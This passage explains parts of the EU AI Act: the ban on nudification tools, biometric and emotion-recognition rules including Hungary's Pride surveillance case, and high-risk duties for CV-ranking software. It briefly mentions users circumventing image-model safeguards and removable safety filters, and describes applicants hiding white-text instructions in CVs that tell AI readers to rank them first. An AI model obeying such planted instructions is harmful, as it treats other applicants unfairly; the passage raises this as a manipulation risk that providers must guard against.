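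A general image model with good safeguards is legal even though it can draw naked people. Köver gives OpenAI and Google as examples of providers that block requests for nude pictures of a person, and notes that users can get around these blocks. That does not by itself make the models illegal, but the providers have to anticipate foreseeable tricks and respond when somebody reports a new one.

A provider breaks the ban if it offers the same model without safeguards and a plain request reliably produces a nude picture of a real person, even if the marketing shows only landscapes and birthday cards. Köver adds that the ban applies to the part of a general-purpose product that generates the forbidden content, so a company would not necessarily have to withdraw the whole chatbot.

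Clothes try-on tools, which show customers how a jacket would look on them, are not banned as long as they expose no intimate parts. A lingerie shop needs safeguards if its tool renders transparent fabric on any photo that a customer uploads, including a photo of a colleague, because nudity is then a foreseeable and reproducible outcome. The shop could restrict the tool to opaque garments or check that the customer is the person in the picture.

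### How good the safeguards must be

The standard is less clear than the four cases suggest. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. Under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The difference is important for a large service. In January 2026 the Grok account announced that users had generated more than 5.5 billion images in 30 days. If one in 100,000 of those images were forbidden material that the safeguards failed to block, that would still be 55,000 a month.

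The recital's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse, and acting on reports. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do all of this, but a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that anyone can download to run it) cannot monitor what users do or recall the copies. The European Union therefore considers how a system reaches users, including through open-source release, when judging which corrective measures are reasonable.

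AlgorithmWatch warned that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse could paralyse independent research and leave the market to a few large corporations. According to Köver, the new rules take account of this by treating anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its protections, as the provider of a new system and holding them liable for it.

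That leaves open which modifications are significant. Early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion had a separate safety filter that users could disable by changing a little code. A developer who relies on such a filter today would struggle to argue that it is adequate, because under the recital providers should allow for circumvention that needs no significant technical modification. Removing nude pictures from the training data is harder to circumvent, since the user would have to retrain the model to restore the ability to generate nudity. But the ban applies to AI systems, and a set of weights without an interface is arguably only a model, so authorities may find it easier to pursue whoever builds a website on top of it.

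### Older bans, criminal law and platforms

The older bans fit nudification poorly. The bans on manipulation and exploitation cover systems that distort a person's behaviour, which an undressing app does not do to the person in the picture. Lawmakers described an urgent need for an "explicit" prohibition but also said they wanted to clarify existing obligations, so they did not fully settle whether the older bans had ever applied.

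Other laws did apply. Many countries punish making or sharing such pictures, and a 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires every member state to criminalise some forms of this by June 2027. Criminal law mostly deals with the person who makes or spreads a picture, while the AI Act applies to the company that sells the tool, even if no victim has come forward. The same conduct can break both, and where the AI Act penalty is criminal in nature, member states must make sure nobody is punished twice for the same offence.

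The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, deals with the distribution of these pictures. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) criticises EU law for acting only after the harm is done, for relying on victims to find and report the pictures, and for reserving its strongest duties for the largest platforms although most of the harm occurs on small sites. It also notes that the EU sets no fixed deadline for removal, while the United States and the United Kingdom require it within 48 hours.

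Shultz and colleagues looked for deepfake pornography of all 720 members of the European Parliament by searching for their names on 200 websites known for such material. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with it, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in Parliament. "Associated with" is a broad category, and only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. For 22 members, the search found a "gateway" page that combined the politician's portrait or biography with a link to a nudification app. The ban does not clearly cover gateway pages, because they are not AI systems, but Shultz and colleagues want it to.

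Grok comes under both the AI Act and the DSA, because X is a very large platform under the DSA. Checks on AI built into such a platform start with the risk assessments and audits that the DSA requires, but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. Information from one procedure can be used in the other only if the company agrees, which could slow both down.

### The first days

On 2 December 2026 the Commission sent requests for information under the DSA to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking what they do to stop nudification apps from spreading. For the AI Act, the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* points to a complaint tool for systems under the AI Office and to draft guidelines on the new bans, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

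That morning, nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites still worked in Germany and Italy, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), which was reported with Benjamin Shultz, a co-author of the study on politicians. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that the tenth, a site under Estonian law, had apparently gone offline.

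The two reporters also tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a fictional woman or man, to avoid abusing a real person's photo. No site rejected the picture for its content, eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This is strong evidence of weak filters, but it does not prove that the sites broke the ban, because the ban protects identifiable people and the picture showed nobody real. The reporters suggest a legal safe harbour for tests that use photos donated by volunteers.

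At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The national authorities that generally supervise such sites were unevenly prepared. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur had received more than 40 new staff positions for its AI work, according to Köver. Ireland's AI office was five months old. Austria had not yet named a competent authority, and its Green party, Die Grünen, complained about this in a press release, *Schilling/Grüne* (2026). Lena Schilling, a Green member of the European Parliament who has herself been a target of deepfakes, compared the ban to a speed limit without speed cameras.

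One day is too short to judge enforcement, because an authority must identify the operator and hear its side before ordering a site to close. But the operators had known the date since July, and nine evidently were not worried enough to leave.

### Explaining the ban to the public

This ban may be easier to explain than the others, although that is a judgement based on its wording and history, not on survey evidence. Many people remember the Grok images, and a victim can see the harm in the picture, whereas someone with a bad social score may never learn that the score exists. Consent is also a more familiar idea than a "material distortion of behaviour".

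People who remember the ban as the response to Grok can be misled about its scope. They will expect it to cover bikini pictures and may also expect it to punish the person who typed the request. A woman who finds a fake picture of herself in a bikini may therefore complain to an AI authority when she would have a better case under data protection law or her country's rules on the use of a person's image.

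## Face and emotion recognition at several risk levels

Four of the nine bans on the European Commission's public list concern biometrics, the measurement of people's faces, voices, movements and similar characteristics. The same page lists remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation only as high-risk. Both classifications are correct because the AI Act treats the same software differently depending on who uses it, where and when.

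In one of the Commission's examples, a call centre may not use software to detect anger in its employees' voices. According to *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the ban does not cover the same analysis of customers' voices. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* says this holds only if the software does not track the employees at the same time. Since both people are on the same call, the company would have to keep their voices on separate channels and analyse only the customer's.

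| Use | Treatment under the AI Act | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Someone unlocks a phone with their face | No specific duties | One-to-one check of a willing user |
| Police scan faces in a street, live, to find a pickpocket | Banned | Pickpocketing is not serious enough for an exception |
| Police scan faces in a street, live, to find an abducted child | High-risk; needs a national law and an authorisation | Permitted purpose |
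| Police search last week's station footage for a robber | High-risk | Recorded footage |
| A supermarket compares shoppers' faces with its list of shoplifters | High-risk | The user is not the police |
| A call centre detects anger in employees' voices | Banned | Workplace |
| A call centre detects anger in customers' voices only | High-risk; notice to customers | Customers are not at work |
| Software guesses a customer's mood from a typed complaint | Not emotion recognition | Text is not biometric data |
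| A monitor warns a driver who is falling asleep | Not emotion recognition; vehicle safety law applies | Fatigue is a physical state |
| A company collects faces from social networks for a face search engine | Banned | Untargeted scraping |
| A camera sorts passers-by by presumed religion | Banned | Protected trait |

The call centre's customers have been entitled to a notice since 2 August 2026. Article 50(3) requires deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems to tell people clearly that the system is running, no later than when they are first exposed to it. Systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime are exempt. The high-risk duties for the call centre's software do not start until December 2027, so for now the notice is the main thing the AI Act gives these customers. Article 50(3) does not cover systems that only identify people,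 so a shopper whose face the supermarket scans has to rely on data protection law to be told about it.

### Emotions at work and in education

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include the ban on inferring emotions at work, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025). The final Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban. First, the science is weak. People express anger or joy differently across cultures and situations, so software that reads faces can easily misjudge what they feel. This problem applies equally to customers. Second, employees and students depend on the people who would be monitoring them. Customers who dislike the analysis can hang up, provided they have been told about it.

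Only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data count as emotion recognition, according to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act’s prohibited practices* (2025). The way someone types is biometric, so an employer may not infer anger from the rhythm of an employee's keystrokes. The words the employee types are not biometric, so software that rates the mood of their emails falls outside the ban, although it could be high-risk if the employer uses it to evaluate staff. The Act also distinguishes expressions from emotions, so a system may detect that someone is smiling but not infer that the person is happy.

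The Commission reads "workplace" broadly in the ban on emotion recognition. Conventus Law lists shops, cars and temporary sites as examples. The ban also applies to software that tracks the emotional tone of a team's video calls, and it protects job applicants during recruitment and prospective students during admission tests. CMS gives emotion detection in an online language course as an example of what the ban does not cover.

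The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons. Software that helps an autistic employee read colleagues' faces could qualify as medical. The European Commission interprets the exception narrowly, so general monitoring of stress or burnout does not qualify. It also takes safety to mean protecting people's lives and health, not protecting goods from theft. The Commission's guidelines also tolerate emotion recognition for an employee's own training, as long as the results do not reach the personnel department or affect promotion. Article 5 contains no exception for training, so a court might disagree.

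A fatigue monitor for lorry drivers or pilots does not need the exception, because tiredness and pain are not emotions. If a haulage company updated its cameras to report which drivers look angry, it could seek the exception by arguing that angry drivers cause accidents, but it would have to show that safety is the real purpose and that the software works. That argument would be hard to believe if the company also used the reports in drivers' annual reviews. Even fatigue data would probably make the system high-risk if the company used it to evaluate drivers.

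### Scraped faces and inferred traits

Article 5(1)(e) bans scraping faces for recognition databases only if the scraping is untargeted, meaning that the company collects faces without looking for anyone in particular. The law firm Wiggin notes that the ban does not cover voice samples or image collections that nobody uses for recognition, such as pictures used to train an AI model without identifying the people in them.

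The best-known database of this kind belongs to Clearview AI, an American company that copies photos from websites and social networks and lets police forces search them for a face. By 2024 the database held more than 30 billion images. Data protection authorities acted against Clearview under the GDPR well before the AI Act's ban applied. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The authorities found that Clearview had no legal basis for processing people's facial data and had not properly informed the people affected. France fined it another €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying with the first decision.

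Clearview had no office in the EU and said the GDPR did not apply to it. The Dutch authority said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable. The AI Act raises the maximum fine for a large company from 4% to 7% of worldwide turnover, but a higher fine is no easier to collect from a company without European assets. Regulators can more easily reach Clearview's European customers. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview, and the AI Act bans both the sale and the use of such systems. A police force could still argue that it only searched the database and did not help to build it.

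Article 5(1)(g) bans biometric categorisation systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Age, sex and disability are not on this list, but a system that infers them can be high-risk, because Annex III covers categorisation by sensitive or protected characteristics in general.

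Developers may still label or filter biometric data that they obtained lawfully. Without this exclusion, a company that tagged photos by skin colour to check whether its software fails more often on dark skin might break a rule meant to prevent discrimination. The exclusion also mentions categorising biometric data in law enforcement. Sorting suspects' photos by hair colour is uncontroversial, but it is unclear how much further the police may go.

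### Live searches by police

Of the Act's bans, legislators fought most publicly over the one on real-time remote biometric identification, in Article 5(1)(h). Kieslich and Lünich (2024) recount in *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification* that conservative parties in the European Parliament argued live identification would strengthen domestic security, and that the French government wanted it for the 2024 Olympic Games.

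Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing them with a database. It happens in real time if capture, comparison and identification follow one another without significant delay. Short delays still count as real time, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. A publicly accessible place can be privately owned or require a ticket. Stadiums and shopping centres therefore qualify, but websites and prisons do not. The ban applies only to law enforcement authorities and those acting on their behalf, so it does not cover the supermarket in the table. The GDPR can still stop such systems, and Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million in 2021 for using one.

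Police may use live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

1. To search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people.
2. To prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
3. To locate or identify someone suspected of one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the country's maximum sentence for it is at least four years.

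Police can use live identification only if their country has passed its own law allowing it, and each country may allow fewer purposes than the Act does, or none. A police force must then assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database, and get authorisation for each use from a judge or an independent authority whose decisions are binding. In an emergency, it can start without authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours. If authorisation is refused, it must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

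If police expected an abductor and a kidnapped child at a railway station, a judge in a country with the necessary law could let the police search for those two faces on the station's cameras for six hours. The cameras would also scan the face of everyone else who walked through the station during that time. The search is targeted only in that the police know whom they are looking for, which is why some scholars see the exceptions as loopholes for widespread surveillance.

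### Searches of recordings

If police search footage after the event, the system is high-risk and Article 26(10) sets the conditions. These are much looser:

| | Live search | Later search |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 16 kinds of serious crime | Any criminal offence |
| Authorisation | Before use, or applied for within 24 hours if urgent | Before use, or applied for within 48 hours |
| New national law | Required | Not required; countries may be stricter |
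| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

Police do not need authorisation for a later search when they are first identifying a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If a camera films a man breaking a shop window, they can look up his face without asking a judge. This is presumably one of the most common uses. Untargeted searches remain illegal unless they are linked to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a threat of a crime or a specific missing person. In both kinds of search, nobody may make a decision that harms a person legally based on the software's output alone.

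The usual justification for treating live and later searches differently is that a live system scans everybody, whether or not a crime has happened, while police normally search recordings to investigate a crime. But recordings show everybody too, and police can search months of them to find out who attended a demonstration. The Act also does not specify how many minutes must pass before a search no longer counts as live. Both problems came up in Hungary.

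### Hungary and Budapest Pride

On 18 March 2025, six weeks after the AI Act's first bans began to apply, Hungary's parliament amended its laws on assembly, infractions and face recognition. The changes in effect banned LGBTQ demonstrations such as Budapest Pride and made attending one an infraction, according to *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, a legal analysis by several civil liberties groups. Participants faced fines of 200,000 forints (about €500) (Euronews, 2025). The changes also let police use face recognition against even minor infractions. The version of the analysis published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, gives jaywalking as an example.

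Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who monitors the AI Act, concluded that Hungary's facial recognition plans violated it. AlgorithmWatch explained that the Act's ban on live identification has no exception for prosecuting a misdemeanour. The civil liberties groups asked the European Commission to start infringement proceedings, in a letter quoted in Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*. Seventeen EU countries called on Hungary to revise the measures, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ+ surveillance*.

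The Commission was more cautious. Heise's *Pride parades* reported that its spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that a breach depended on whether the police identified people live or only afterwards, and that data protection rules applied in either case. This distinction offers the best defence of the Hungarian law, which provides for the analysis of still images at the request of designated bodies. That sounds like a later search, and it would be one if the police went through their photos the following week, but if an officer at the march sent in a photo and got a name back within minutes, the search would arguably be live.

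Hungary could also have argued that the ban did not apply, since the AI Act defines law enforcement by reference to criminal offences and attending a banned march was only an infraction. The civil liberties groups pointed out that, under Hungarian law, data processing for law enforcement includes processing related to infractions. It would also be perverse if police needed a judge's permission to scan a crowd for a murderer but not for jaywalkers.

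The claim that Hungary broke the AI Act is therefore plausible, but it depends on how the police used the system, which nobody outside the force seems to have established. If they searched only afterwards, the relevant rule would have been Article 26(10), which did not yet apply. The claims under the EU's data protection directive for police and its Charter of Fundamental Rights depend much less on timing.

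The police banned the 2025 march in Budapest, but 200,000 to 300,000 people came anyway, according to *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). The organisers estimated 350,000 to 400,000. ECNL and two other civil liberties groups called on the EU to protect participants in the Pride march in Pécs from AI surveillance, according to EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025). ECNL reports that people saw facial recognition vans at both marches, but the sightings do not show whether the vans identified anyone. Even a proven breach in Budapest could not have led to a fine under the AI Act, because the march took place in June and the penalties did not apply until August.

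Prosecutors charged Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, and the organiser of Pécs Pride, Géza Buzás-Hábel. Czene (2026) reported in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* that they dropped the charges after the EU Court of Justice ruled on 21 April 2026 that part of Hungary's child protection law violated EU law. The assembly ban relied on that law. The judgment was about the portrayal of homosexuality and transgender people to minors, so it left the face recognition question open.

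By then Viktor Orbán had lost the April election, and Péter Magyar became prime minister in May. Police allowed the June 2026 march, although the ban was still law. The organisers counted at least 50,000 people, according to HVG's *Itt vannak a legjobb képek* (2026). Szabolcs Hegyi of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union told Czene that the police had not explained why they treated the two years differently, and that they could use the provision again if the political situation changed. Magyar's government was willing to amend the provision if civil groups thought this necessary, according to RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026).

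On 13 October 2026, Hungary's parliament voted by 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the child protection law, according to *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). This removes most of the basis for banning Pride. It is unclear whether parliament has also repealed the 2025 rules on face recognition, which were still in force in June according to *Szabad a Pride, de érvényben maradtak a jogszabályok* (Kárpáti). If those rules remain, police can still use face recognition against people at any other banned demonstration. Activists welcomed the vote but called for changes to other Orbán-era laws, according to *The Hungarian parliament scraps Orbán’s anti-LGBTQ measures* (Thorpe, 2026).

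### A German survey on live and later searches

The legality of Hungary's system may depend on a few minutes' delay. Kieslich and Lünich tested whether this kind of distinction matters to citizens. In June and July 2023, they surveyed 983 Germans online and assigned each to one of four scenarios. In each scenario, police used remote biometric identification either live or on recordings, and either to prosecute criminals or to secure public events. Participants rated their support for a ban, compulsory independent audits, and registration in a public database, each on a scale from 1 (no support) to 5 (total support).

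Whether people read about live identification or later searches made no clear difference to any of their answers. Support for a ban was 0.01 points higher among those who read about live identification (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.20). Their support for audits was 0.14 points lower and their support for registration 0.05 points higher, but both intervals included zero. So if live identification alarmed these people more than later searches, it probably raised their support for a ban by less than a fifth of a point. The purpose of the search had no clear effect either.

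Kieslich and Lünich conclude that citizens do not distinguish between the uses, and they question the public's ability to join such detailed debates. The second conclusion goes too far. The policy questions were about remote biometric identification in general, so many participants may have given their view of the whole technology, whatever scenario they had just read. Each participant also saw only one scenario, and might well have rated live scanning and recorded footage differently after reading about them side by side. People can also understand the distinction and still reject it, which Kieslich and Lünich allow for when they leave open whether participants saw the two uses as equally risky.

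The participants came from a volunteer panel, so the survey does not represent Germany's population. It took place before the Act was final and did not test opinions about the Act's safeguards, such as the need for a judge's permission.

Attitudes mattered far more than scenarios. Each extra point of belief that the technology discriminates went with about 0.54 points more support for a ban, compared with 0.26 for registration and 0.16 for audits. People who trusted the police or AI were less keen on a ban, but trust had no clear link to support for the milder measures. Audits and registration would therefore be easier to agree on than a ban, although these are correlations and could have other causes. Participants who had heard of the AI Act favoured a ban by 0.43 points more than those who had not. Learning about the Act may make people warier of face recognition, or people who already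 worry about surveillance may be more likely to read about it.

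## Recruitment software and the high-risk rules

CV-sorting software is one of the European Commission's standard examples of a high-risk system. The Commission explains that people often can't find out why an AI system reached a decision, so it can be hard to tell whether someone was unfairly turned down for a job.

Suppose a software firm sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and a logistics company buys it to fill a job that 400 people have applied for. The software firm is the provider and the logistics company is the deployer. The applicants are affected persons, and most will never learn where the tool ranked them.

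### Classifying the tool

The provider has to classify the tool before selling it. A ranking tool filters applications and evaluates candidates, so it falls under the employment entry in Annex III, point 4.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, contain the most detailed official reading of this entry. The Commission interprets evaluation broadly. A tool counts if it appreciably influences the hiring decision, for example by moving some applicants up the list, even if it does not decide who gets the job.

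Article 6(3) then offers four exemptions. A provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if it is intended to do one of the following:

1. perform a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews or checking a lawyer's bar number against the official register
2. improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as tidying the wording of a recruiter's finished interview notes
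3. detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
4. prepare for an assessment, for example by converting all CVs to the same file format

None of these tasks should materially influence the decision. A system needs to meet only one exemption, and the provider does not have to show separately that the system is harmless. But the Commission wants the exemptions interpreted narrowly, and it does not count scoring or ranking input, or sorting it into "useful" and "less useful", as a narrow procedural task.

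A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if an exemption seems to fit. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or likely performance at work. A tool that ranks people by how well they suit a job therefore profiles them.

The profiling rule can also apply to tools that do not assess applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses AI to check whether its recruiters are departing from earlier hiring patterns. The tool could fit the third exemption, but it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it profiles them and remains high-risk. A similar audit of anonymised records from completed hiring rounds is exempt.

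### Changing what the tool does

The table applies the Commission's draft to variations on the tool.

| What the software does | Result | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Puts information from CVs into a searchable database | Listed but exempt | No judgement of applicants |
| Writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications | Listed but exempt | A person set the criteria |
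| Decides which qualifications the job needs | High-risk | The software shapes who can succeed |
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter, who makes the decision | High-risk | Influence on the decision; profiling |
| Rejects applicants whose score is too low | High-risk | Same purpose as the ranking tool |
| Advises applicants on improving their own CVs | Not listed | The applicant controls it |
| Flags discriminatory wording in a job advertisement | Not listed | It does not select people |
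| Infers emotions from applicants' faces in video interviews | Banned | Workplace ban covers recruitment |

The version that only reformats CVs is the easiest to exempt. The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. Either exemption would give the same result, but a final version should correct the error.

It is harder to say when a database search becomes a ranking. Recruiters may search the exempt database, but the Commission classes as high-risk a recruitment agency's tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, searches CV databases and professional websites, and produces a shortlist. Adding a "best matches first" button to a database would probably make it high-risk too, even if the provider's engineers consider the button minor. Selling the button as a separate module would not avoid this, because the Commission assesses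 connected parts together if their joint output influences decisions about individuals.

Recruitment tools that rank applicants and those that reject them are both high-risk. Human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by requiring a recruiter to approve every rejection. Whether a person makes the decision matters more under the GDPR, which restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect someone.

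Some companies sell a general AI assistant but prohibit using it for recruitment in their terms of service. According to the European Commission, such a clause does not exempt the assistant from the high-risk rules if the company's examples or sales material promote that use. An assistant advertised with a picture of a recruiter sorting CVs would therefore be high-risk.

All of this could still change, and even the final guidelines will not bind the courts. *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, gives the original deadline for the guidelines as 2 February 2026, more than three months before the draft appeared. Companies could comment until 23 July. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version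 by the end of 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have done so by early December. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemptions could be narrower than many providers expect.

### Bias in AI hiring

Because hundreds of companies may use the same ranking tool, a bias in it can affect many more applicants than the same bias in a single recruiter.

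In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks had several commercial and open language models decide which candidates to interview. They found that telling the models not to discriminate, which earlier work had suggested was enough to remove bias, stopped working once they added realistic details such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. Removing names would not reliably solve the problem, because the models could also infer a candidate's background from clues such as the college they had attended. The bias was not visible in the models' written reasoning.

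Wilson and Caliskan found nearly the opposite in 2024, using a different kind of model, one that measures how closely a CV matches a job description. Those models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%.

The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model and how a company sets it up. A provider therefore cannot rely on a published result about someone else's system, or even on a test of its own model under simpler conditions. Both experiments show that bias can appear without anyone intending it, and that reading the tool's explanations may not be enough to find it. Because they used general models and artificial hiring tasks, they do not show how often commercial tools in Europe discriminate.

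People often expect a human decision-maker to catch such errors. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI. Without AI, or when its recommendations showed no racial preference, participants selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. The AI was simulated and no real jobs were at stake, but the result supports the Commission's decision to ignore human involvement when it classifies these tools.

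### What the provider must do

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set the requirements for the tool itself. The first is risk management, which continues for as long as the tool is in use. The provider must identify how the tool could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, and reduce those risks to an acceptable level. For a ranking tool, the obvious risk is discrimination. One foreseeable misuse is an employer looking only at the top ten names when the provider designed the tool to put 400 applications in a sensible reading order.

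The provider must also test the tool against measures it has set in advance. If the tool shortlists 60 of 200 men and 36 of 200 equally qualified women, the rates are 30% and 18%, and the provider needs to find out why they differ. The Act does not specify how large a gap is acceptable. A provider that chose its threshold only after seeing these results would break the rule on setting measures in advance.

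Article 10 requires the data used for training and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. The provider must also look for biases and correct them. For example, a tool trained on a transport company's past hires, most of them men, could learn to favour men even if the data didn't state anyone's gender, because hobbies, career breaks and choice of words can all indicate it.

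To find out whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic group, the provider usually needs to know which test applicants belong to it. The GDPR restricts the use of such data. The European Union's 2026 amendment therefore adds Article 4a, which allows providers to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias, if not before. The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, but the amendment extends it to employers and to providers of other AI systems. Article 4a already applies, so the software firm could run these tests now, well before it has to.

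The provider must write technical documentation before the tool goes on sale. Small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps may use a simplified form, which the Commission must produce. The tool must also log events automatically. If an applicant complained in 2028, a useful log would show which version of the model had ranked them and whether the recruiter had changed the order.

**Accuracy** is hard to define in recruitment. A tumour detector's results can be checked against whether patients have tumours, but nobody knows how the 399 applicants who did not get the job would have performed. A provider might measure how often its tool agrees with experienced recruiters, but a tool that had copied the recruiters' prejudices would then score well. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and makes the provider state that level in the instructions, but it does not define accuracy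 for tools that assess job applicants.

The same article requires protection against manipulation. Some applicants hide instructions in white text in their CVs, telling any AI that reads them to rank the applicant first. A ranking tool that followed these instructions would be unfair to the other applicants.

Providers must give employers instructions that explain the tool's purpose, its limits and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. Where appropriate, the instructions must include how well it performs for particular groups. If the provider tested the tool only on CVs in English and German, an employer in Lisbon ought to know that before buying it.

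The provider must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, disregarding its ranking and switching it off. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A screen that shows each applicant's score in large green or red numbers would make that tendency worse. The provider could instead ask recruiters to record their own view of an applicant before they see the score, although the Act does not require this.

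### Self-assessment and the public database

Before selling recruitment software, the provider has to check that it meets all these requirements. The provider does this itself, with no outside assessor. It reviews its quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which is also found on toys and kettles. The marking means only that the provider declares its own product compliant, though applicants could easily mistake it for official approval.

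The provider also registers the tool in an EU database that the public can search. The entry names the provider, describes the tool's purpose and how it works, and includes the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. Public authorities that use high-risk systems must also register their use, but private employers do not have to. An applicant will be able to look up the ranking tool, but the database will not show that the logistics company uses it.

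A provider that claims one of the four exemptions still has to register. It must also document its reasoning before it sells the system. The Commission expects this documentation to describe the system's purpose, why the system would normally be high-risk, which exemption applies and why, and why the system does not profile people.

The public will see less of this reasoning than it would have under the original Act. The Commission had proposed abolishing registration for exempt systems. The European Union kept it in the 2026 amendment, calling it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but entries will no longer include a summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption or a list of the countries where the system is available. An entry for the CV reformatter will still include the tool's purpose and the exemption the provider relies on. A journalist could notice that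 a product advertised as finding the best candidates was registered as a preparatory tool, but would have to ask the company why.

Market surveillance authorities can demand the file and reclassify the system. They can also fine the provider if they find that it misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk rules. The European Commission encourages employers to check the database before they buy an exempt system. This is sensible because an employer that relies on a wrong exemption would probably not know that it had duties of its own.

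### What the employer must do

The logistics company has to use the tool according to its instructions and assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. An intern who is not allowed to depart from the ranking would not qualify. If the company controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. If it asks for ten years of uninterrupted experience that the job does not require, it could disadvantage parents and people who have been ill, however carefully the provider tested the software.

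The company must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think the tool is discriminating, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That could be too short for some disputes. In France, for example, people have five years to claim compensation for discrimination at work.

Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives, following any national procedures. This would apply if the logistics company also used the tool to choose staff for promotion. Outside applicants are not yet its workers, but a separate provision requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. The company could do this with a clear sentence in the job advertisement. A rejected applicant may also have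 a right to an explanation of the system's role.

The AI Act lets member states keep or introduce stricter rules to protect workers, and it also allows collective agreements on AI.

Before using the ranking tool, a public employer such as a city council must also assess how it could affect fundamental rights and send the result to the market surveillance authority. The same duty applies to private companies that provide public services, but it would not apply to the logistics company. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has published a draft template for these assessments and is taking comments until 15 January 2027.

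### Why the rules were postponed

The 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were late.

Standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows the official ones is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. A standard could, for example, turn the requirement for "sufficiently representative" data into a procedure that engineers can carry out. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. The European Parliament's research service records that the bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. The first official standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

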